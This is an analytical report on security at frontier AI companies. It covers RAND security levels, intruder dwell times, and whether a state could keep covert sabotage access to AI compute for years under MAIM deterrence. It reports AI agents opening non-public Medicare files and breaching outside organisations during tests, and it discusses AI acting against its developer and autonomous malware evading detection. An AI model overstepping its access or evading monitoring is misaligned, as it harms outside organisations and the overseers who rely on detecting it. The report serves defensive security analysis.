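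| Level | Meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional attackers who make a moderate effort or choose targets opportunistically |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations, disgruntled employees and other insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

RAND writes that an SL4 system "can likely" stop its intended attackers, but says more cautiously that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The leading states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the top-priority operations that call for SL5. Defending against Volt Typhoon and the groups behind BRICKSTORM would probably require SL4, or SL5 if a government made one AI company a top priority.

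RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an intruder had a 30% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and 0.007% at SL5. But layers often share a weakness, such as a common supplier or an administrator with access to everything. If there were a 1% chance that an intruder could use such a weakness to defeat every layer at once, adding layers could not reduce the risk below 1%.

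Most of the measures aim to keep intruders out or prevent them from copying the weights, but a few would also shorten the time an intruder could stay hidden. SL3 requires decoy systems that can expose an intruder who touches them. SL4 requires ongoing checks for compromise on every device with access, and hardware protection for monitoring logs, which would make it harder for intruders to delete their traces. SL5 adds regular, rigorous inspections of devices. It also puts security ahead of keeping systems running, so staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

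The levels are a less reliable guide to protection against sabotage because RAND considered only theft, not attacks that would corrupt a model or make it unavailable. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a limit on how fast data can leave the building is a strong defence against theft. At one megabit a second, copying a single terabyte would take about 93 days. That limit would not stop an intruder who wants to stay inside and disrupt the facility later.

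Thiergart and colleagues extend SL5 to cover corruption and disruption as well as theft. They write that the building rules a company needs depend on whether it fears only theft or also sabotage. A facility could therefore meet the rules for theft alone and still be poorly prepared for an intruder waiting to cause damage.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would protect against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also wrote that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, long-term attackers such as state groups) stay hidden for years. That is far longer than the median in Mandiant's espionage cases. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, a claim outsiders cannot check.

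### What AI companies have achieved

Several developers publish frameworks that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. RAND's examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks commit a company to future measures but do not show how secure its facilities are today. In late 2026, no developer seems to have published which RAND level its facilities meet, or an outside assessment against those levels.

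The best available estimate is 17 months old. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, that in her personal view most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, so she was well placed to judge, but she was not reporting the results of an audit. Companies may have made considerable progress since then. But even if all of them have reached SL3, its measures are not meant to stop the state groups responsible for the longest known intrusions.

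The task force's plans suggest that SL5 is still some way off. Its draft standard, published in March 2026, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they may not endorse all of it.

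RAND has become more optimistic about at least one kind of facility. In 2024 it wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 facilities that, according to the report, companies can build today with proven technologies. The design uses one-way data links and mathematical proofs that key parts behave as intended.

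The two positions are compatible because the 2026 design covers only inference, which means running a trained model. An inference centre can run a small, stable set of programs, whereas researchers who train new models constantly change their code and move large amounts of data. The design therefore offers little reassurance about training clusters, and even if companies can build such an inference centre, they may not be running one. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which would hardly be necessary if companies were already close.

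Outside assessment is also difficult because there is no agreed standard. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data centres were lacking, and NIST accepted comments on their draft until 25 September. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on the subject that month included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An auditor in late 2026 could use any of these, so two companies that passed different audits might not be equally secure.

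### How quickly companies noticed their own AI agents

AI companies took weeks or months to notice or disclose some unauthorised activity in 2026. The known cases involved the companies' own AI agents rather than foreign intruders. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests as far back as April, 91 to 120 days earlier. Anthropic may have noticed the breaches well before disclosing them, so this range is only an upper limit on how long detection took.

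None of these intervals is a dwell time in the usual sense, because the agents had permission to run on the companies' systems and broke the rules elsewhere. In one respect the agents should have been easier to spot than a foreign intruder, who would try to avoid leaving records, because the companies operated them and could in principle have recorded every command. But security teams may watch for strange logins more closely than they watch their own tests. The delays suggest that activity inside an AI company can go unexamined for weeks, but they cannot be used to estimate how long a spy would go undetected there.

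Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that acts against its developer as a distinct kind of insider, though their draft does not yet include measures specific to it. They argue that many defences against state intruders would also work against such a model. If so, a company that learned to detect its own AI agents' misconduct within hours would probably also get better at detecting human intruders on the same systems.

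### How AI could help intruders stay hidden

Mandiant and Sophos both saw little effect from AI on the breaches they investigated in 2025, but a few campaigns that year relied heavily on it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe one that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. AI carried out 80–90% of the work. One campaign of this size would barely affect statistics based on hundreds of cases.

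AI models have since become better at intrusion. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The institute stressed that the networks were small and weakly defended. The result is evidence that models can get through a network, but it provides little evidence about whether they could remain unnoticed for months in a well-monitored one.

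Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to be harder to detect than conventional attacks. An agent can write new code for each victim and vary its behaviour, so a description of one attack soon becomes useless for finding others. BRICKSTORM's operators already used different malware samples for each victim, and AI would make this easier. If so, discovering the attackers at one victim would be less likely to end their access to the others.

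AI could also reduce an intruder's need for outside contact, which is one of the main ways intruders give themselves away. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that malware able to make its own decisions might work with little or no outside instruction. In the earlier example, an intruder with a 5% chance of exposure per contact had even odds of exposure after 14 contacts. At one contact a year, that would take 14 years. Routine equipment replacement would probably end the access before then, and an agent that repaired its own footholds would leave new traces each time.

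Large numbers of attacks could also overwhelm defenders. AI agents might run thousands of intrusions in parallel, more than a human group could manage. A careful intruder might then escape notice because analysts were busy with the others.

However, an attacker who uses a commercial AI service must send instructions through the company that runs it. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its product. AI providers may therefore become a new source of outside warnings, which matter most for devices that victims do not monitor. Attackers can make such warnings less likely by splitting their work among several providers, as some already do, or by running a freely available model on their own computers.

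### How AI could help defenders find them

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. In the 32-step test, for example, if defenders have the same independent chance p of noticing each step and always act on what they notice, an intruder completes all 32 steps unseen with probability (1 − p)³².

| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps unseen |
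|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

Raising detection from 1% to 5% per step cuts the intruder's chances by almost three-quarters. The benefit is smaller against an intruder who has already finished those steps and is staying mostly inactive, since there are fewer actions left to detect.

Automated triage, in which AI sorts and interprets security alerts, is the most obvious way to make such an improvement. If analysts have a two-thirds chance of missing each genuine alert, roughly in line with the estimates Liu and colleagues cited, an intruder who sets off five has a 13% chance that nobody examines any of them. If an AI system read every alert and recognised 80% of the genuine ones, the chance of missing all five would fall to 0.03%.

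That figure assumes that the system's mistakes are independent, which is probably too generous. A system that misjudges one kind of behaviour is likely to misjudge it every time. In the worst case it would miss all five alerts for 20% of intruders, which is worse than the overworked analysts. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may also write material to mislead AI systems that check code, and they consider reliable detection of such material an open research problem. Keeping some human review would reduce the chance that one blind spot hides an intruder for years.

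There seems to be no published measurement of how well AI finds old intrusions. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues were still recommending that AI companies, defenders and researchers develop and test triage tools. AI could plausibly help, because searching months of logs for faint patterns takes time that analysts rarely have, but it cannot search deleted records. Many organisations delete detailed activity data within weeks, so a new tool would find little evidence of an intruder who entered a year ago and has been quiet since. If AI made logs easier to analyse, it would be worthwhile to store them for longer, but this would help only with intrusions that began after the company changed its policy.

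AI will probably help defenders most where they already have good records, such as on office computers and servers that run EDR, and least where they have few, as with firmware, suppliers' equipment and cooling controllers. If intruders respond by moving to those places, typical dwell times could fall while the longest ones stay the same or grow. Adding sensors to neglected equipment may therefore do more to expose a long-term intruder than adding AI to systems that defenders already watch closely.

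## Could access to guarded AI compute be kept alive for years?

A single foothold in a well-guarded AI facility would probably not last three years. On the simplest assumptions, the known espionage cases imply a 0.2% to 6% chance that it would. Some corrections could raise that to nearly 30%, but frequent hardware changes and closer monitoring would lower it. A state that kept breaking in could probably maintain a presence somewhere in an AI company for years, but it could not rely on disrupting a model's training on a particular day.

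### Who would need access to last

Some strategists want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, and that fear of sabotage would discourage both sides from racing. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

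The threatened attacks range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Covert sabotage is the least likely to start a war, but the attacker needs access to the rival's systems when it decides to act.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the clearest case that states can prepare such sabotage. They argue that a military cyber command "does not need much excuse" to develop attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is its job even when little is at stake. They also describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", and think a company that fixed it would fall behind its competitors because of the time and effort required.

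The Volt Typhoon case supports the claim about motive, since US agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. Lax security is weaker evidence for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention it because it lets well-resourced states steal the companies' information, which can take only a day, whereas a saboteur may have to keep access for years before acting.

Critics doubt that the sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call such attacks "theoretical and not guaranteed to succeed". A victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere, and a state that lacks confidence in its own attack cannot make a credible threat. A reply posted under their article counters that states could cripple any project that depends on large concentrations of computing power, as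 all the leading projects then did. This argument applies better to missile strikes than to hidden access, because a victim can change its passwords much more easily than it can move a data centre.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the run ended. They could then return to a version saved earlier, even if they did not notice the sabotage immediately.

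MIRI also doubts that malware could damage enough of the hardware. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips differ from one another, sit in many places and belong to several organisations, and a company that saw some of them failing could switch off the rest. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop either. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of such games depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

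*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists "Is repeated sabotage viable?" as an open question. Each attack may use up a method, and each side will strengthen its defences, so the number of usable methods could fall to zero. Barnett and Scher also ask whether slow-moving governments would have methods ready in advance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs to hold off dangerous projects only "for some years", until states can reach an agreement they can verify. It can also be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. Three years is therefore a reasonable test of whether hidden access could last long enough to support MAIM, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not name a number.

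The security of AI companies is also partly a matter of policy. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Barnett and Scher note that deterrence through the threat of sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. A company would find that balance hard to strike, because a gap in monitoring that hides one country's saboteurs would also hide another country's thieves.

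### The odds under a constant hazard

With a constant hazard and an average life of m, the share of access that survives for a time t is

S(t) = exp(−t/m)

Mandiant's espionage figures give two values of m, the average life of access. The median dwell time of 122 days for espionage cases in 2025 corresponds to an average of 176 days, and the BRICKSTORM intrusions had an average of 393 days. The last column shows the average life that access would need for an even chance of lasting three years. This is about 4.3 years, since exp(−3/m) = 1/2 gives m = 3/0.693.

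| Time since entry | Median of 122 days | Average of 393 days | Average of 4.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 40% | 79% |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 16% | 63% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 6% | 50% |
| 5 years | 0.003% | 1% | 31% |

To have an even chance of surviving three years, access would have to last four times as long on average as it did in BRICKSTORM, which is among the longest-lasting campaigns that investigators have measured.

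A state that wants to deter a rival does not need access to last exactly three years, however. It needs access on the day the rival does something intolerable, which could come sooner. If that day is equally likely to fall anywhere in a period T, the chance that an untouched foothold is still alive when it comes is the average height of the survival curve over the period:

average = (1 − exp(−T/m)) × m/T

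For three years, this chance is 16% using the median of 122 days, 34% using the BRICKSTORM average, and 72% using an average life of 4.3 years. A foothold with a one-in-three chance of working has some value to an attacker but is a weak basis for a threat.

Both Mandiant figures measure dwell time rather than how long access lasted, and come from law firms, software companies and other ordinary victims. The estimates are therefore only a starting point for AI facilities.

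### What could make access last longer

Both figures leave out intrusions that nobody finds. If those end only when routine changes happen to remove them, 58% would last three years at the 0.05% daily rate used earlier for an unmonitored appliance. If there is also one undiscovered intrusion for every four that investigators find, 12% of all intrusions would last three years, compared with 0.2% of the discovered ones, which last a median of 122 days.

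That increase depends on equipment that rarely changes. At the monitored server's rate of 0.20% a day, only 11% of the undiscovered intrusions, and about 2.4% of all intrusions, would last three years. Hiding from the security team is much less useful if a technician is likely to replace the machine.

The odds also rise if the daily chance of discovery falls as an intrusion ages. Mandiant's 2025 cases gave the rough estimate, worked out earlier, of a 0.2% daily chance for intruders who have already stayed hidden for a year. If that is right, 23% of them would last another two years. Since 13% of espionage intrusions pass the one-year mark, this would raise the share that last three years from 0.2% to about 3%.

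The chance that an intrusion lasts three years could be much higher still if careless and careful intruders differ more sharply. In the earlier example that combined the two groups into an overall median of 122 days, 29% of intrusions would last three years. The same published median is compatible with a chance of 0.2% or 29%, and we can't tell from the median alone which is closer. Volt Typhoon's five-year cases show that some intrusions last more than three years.

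If a government saw an AI company's project as a threat to its own survival, it would also assign its best attackers to that company. If they could halve the hazard that BRICKSTORM faced, their chance of keeping access for three years would rise from 6% to 25%.

### What could make it end sooner

Stronger defences make access less likely to last. If the hazard of losing access is constant, doubling it squares the share of intrusions that survive, so a 40% chance of lasting one year becomes 16%, and a 6% chance of lasting three years becomes 0.4%. At a facility that met RAND's SL4, with continual checks of every device that has access, the hazard would probably be more than double that at an average law firm. Most AI companies were probably well short of SL4 when Thiergart gave her estimate in May 2025.

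Among the well-defended victims described earlier, SolarWinds and F5 had the longest known intrusions, at about 23 and 20 months. None of the cases reached three years, but that is weak evidence that an intrusion can't last that long, because the sample is tiny and the SolarWinds intruders left by choice.

Hardware turnover is a bigger obstacle to lasting access in a training cluster than in most networks. In a cluster of 10,000 servers, a foothold on one server would have a 90% chance of escaping replacement for three years if technicians replaced one server a day, but only 7% if they replaced one an hour. Companies also replace whole generations of chips. If a company retired its servers after four years, a foothold planted at a random point in that cycle would have only a 25% chance of having at least three years left. Combined with the 90% chance at one replacement a day, that gives the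 foothold about a 22% chance of lasting three years, ignoring the risk of detection.

An intruder could move to new machines as the company replaced old ones, but each move would create another chance of discovery. A saboteur might also keep access to a cluster that no longer matters, because a company that builds a larger one may move its important training runs there and use the old one for routine work.

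These effects hardly apply to a cooling controller, which may stay in place for as long as the building does. They apply only partly to passwords and signing keys, which staff can change in minutes but often leave unchanged for years, as Microsoft did with the key that Storm-0558 stole.

### Ten footholds instead of one

An intruder can plant several footholds. If ten footholds each have a 6% chance of lasting three years, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is

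1 − (1 − 0.062)¹⁰ = 47%

Real footholds share risks, because one alert or published report can expose all ten. The table divides each foothold's total hazard into a part that affects only that foothold and a part that ends all ten together. The chance that a given foothold lasts three years is 6% in every row.

| Share of the hazard that is common to all ten | Chance that at least one lasts three years |
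|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| A quarter | 37% |
| Half | 23% |
| Three-quarters | 12% |
| All | 6% |

When half of the hazard is shared, even a thousand footholds could not raise the chance of keeping access for three years above 25%, because that is the chance of avoiding a shared discovery for that long. Spreading footholds across the company, its suppliers and the building would reduce the shared part. Using different malware for each victim, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, protects against discoveries at other victims but not against a thorough search of a single network.

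The table also treats the number of footholds as fixed. An intruder who is still inside can replace footholds that fail, which is probably how the longest intrusions survive. Responders learn from each foothold they find, so their chance of finding the others probably changes.

### Breaking in again instead of waiting

A state may not need to keep access alive if it can get back in when it wants to. Attackers already tend to exploit flaws before a patch exists, and AI may make such flaws easier to find. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Center is an interested party, since Hendrycks directs it, and an attacker who exploited a browser flaw would still need to take further steps to reach a training cluster.

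Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, writes that attackers can now automate and speed up work that once took a state months of careful reconnaissance. It also mentions Project Glasswing, in which a coalition of organisations responded to a new model before its release. Defenders can use the same discoveries to fix the flaws, so it is unclear whether breaking in will become easier for long.

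Stolen credentials can also let an intruder back in. In one BRICKSTORM intrusion, Yoder and colleagues found traces consistent with a tool that extracted every password from the victim's password vault. In at least two others, the intruders copied whole servers, including some that manage accounts. Kutscher reports that intruders have also used a network device's own recording functions to read passwords passing through it. A victim who removed all the malware would still have to change every password the intruder might have seen.

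Getting back into a network does not restore an intruder's knowledge of how the target works, which a saboteur needs more than a spy does. Sandworm spent 14 of the 19 months before its first blackout learning how to operate the equipment. An evicted intruder keeps some of that knowledge in any documents already stolen, but it becomes less useful each time the equipment changes.

Barnett and Scher say a state must be able to detect and disrupt a dangerous AI project before its rival finishes it. Hendrycks and Khoja want threats of sabotage to focus on an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation builds the next. They cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider enough time to respond.

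If a state had six months from the first warning, its chance of being ready in time would depend heavily on how long it usually takes to break in and prepare an attack. For the figures below, this time is assumed to follow an exponential distribution.

| Average time to break in and prepare | Chance of being ready within six months |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 95% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 19 months | 27% |

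The last row uses the time between Sandworm's first emails and its first blackout. That operation is a rough guide at best, because the attackers were not rushing and later attackers can learn from it. Mandiant's red teams reached their objectives within a week on average, but as far as Mandiant has disclosed, these usually did not include damaging industrial equipment or a training run. If AI shortened preparation to two months, access held for years would lose most of its value. If it took 19 months, a state would have to prepare before the warning, because starting afterward would usually be too late.

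Repeated attacks would be harder still. Suppose an attacker has ten ways to disrupt a project, and each attack reveals the method it used and prompts an investigation that closes a fifth of the rest. The number of usable methods falls from 10 to about 7, 5, 3 and 2, and then below one, so the attacker can strike about five times. If the victim loses ten days of training each time before going back to a saved version, the total delay is 50 days. To continue indefinitely, the attacker would have to find at least one new method for every attack.

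The numbers are invented, but they show that the answer to Barnett and Scher's question depends on the attacker's supply of new flaws. An attacker with a steady supply could keep a project slow, as the players in MIRI's exercises did, while one whose supply ran out would have caused a short delay and taught the victim how to prevent another. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that even a few attacks would demonstrate resolve and force the rival to spend money on security, but the spending would also make later sabotage harder.

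### How long each kind of access could last

A claim that a state has "access to AI compute" could mean that the state has a presence somewhere in the company, controls a building's power or cooling, or can interfere with the training cluster on demand. The evidence for each is very different.

| Claim | Verdict for three years | Confidence | What breaking in again could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
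| Presence somewhere in the organisation | Likely, for a state that keeps trying | Moderate to high | Almost everything |
| Access to power or cooling systems | Possible, but less than an even chance for one foothold | Low | The connection, but not knowledge of the equipment |
| Reliable access to the training cluster on a chosen day | Unlikely | Moderate to high | Some ways in, but not testing on the current system |

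**Presence in the organisation.** An AI company has employees, offices, contractors and online services, and an intruder needs only one way in. Access also need not be continuous. If each period of access lasts 393 days on average and getting back in takes 60 days, the intruder would be inside on 87% of days. With the 176-day average implied by the 122-day median, the share would be 75%. Both figures leave out the possibility that one break-in alerts the company and makes the next harder.

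F5 and SolarWinds, both in or close to the security business, each had an intruder for more than a year and a half. Volt Typhoon returned to some infrastructure operators for at least five years. Given these cases, a capable state that made it a priority would likely achieve a lasting presence in an AI company. The main reason for doubt is that AI companies may have improved their security considerably since the last public estimate. The intruder might also see little more than email and documents, which would be valuable to a spy but of little use for sabotage.

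Power and cooling systems are the best candidates for a single foothold that lasts for years, but a 50% chance of lasting three years still requires a total hazard of no more than 0.063% a day. In the earlier example of an unmonitored appliance, routine changes alone had a rate of 0.05% a day. At that rate, detection by the victim, warnings from outside, exposure at another victim and the intruder's own mistakes could together add no more than 0.013% a day.

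An intruder would have better odds of keeping access to a controller that nobody updated for a decade, because routine changes would be rarer. No published case shows an intruder staying hidden in an AI data centre's cooling or power equipment for years, and the nearest public comparison, the intrusion at the Littleton utility, lasted about ten months. But few facilities look for such intruders, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that none exist, and confidence in any estimate should be low.

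The damage is also uncertain. A cooling failure could force a company to shut its computers down, and a careful attack might break equipment that takes time to replace. But operators could intervene, as Ukrainian staff did when they restored power by hand within hours, and an attack on one building might not affect the company's other sites.

To attack the training cluster on a chosen day, an intruder needs several things to be true at once. Suppose the intruder has an 80% chance of being somewhere in the company's network that day, a 50% chance of getting from there into the cluster, and a 50% chance that the prepared attack still works on the cluster's current hardware and software. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The second figure would be lower at a better-guarded company, and the third would be lower at one that changes its hardware and software quickly.

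Testing the attack in advance would help, but a test on the real cluster could reveal the intruder, and a test elsewhere would require a close copy of the cluster. Even if the attack worked, the developer could limit the damage by returning to a saved version. An insider with legitimate access might do better than a remote intruder, because the insider could see changes to the cluster as they happened. Companies have the most reason to vet and monitor employees with such access, though it is unclear how well they do so.

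This verdict, held with moderate to high confidence, is about whether an attack would work reliably, not whether one could ever succeed. A 20% chance of disrupting a major training run is a serious risk for the company running it, and might also make a rival government more cautious, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. But Wildeford and Delaney's objection still applies, because a leader who expects the attack to fail four times out of five has good reason not to rely on it in a confrontation between nuclear powers.
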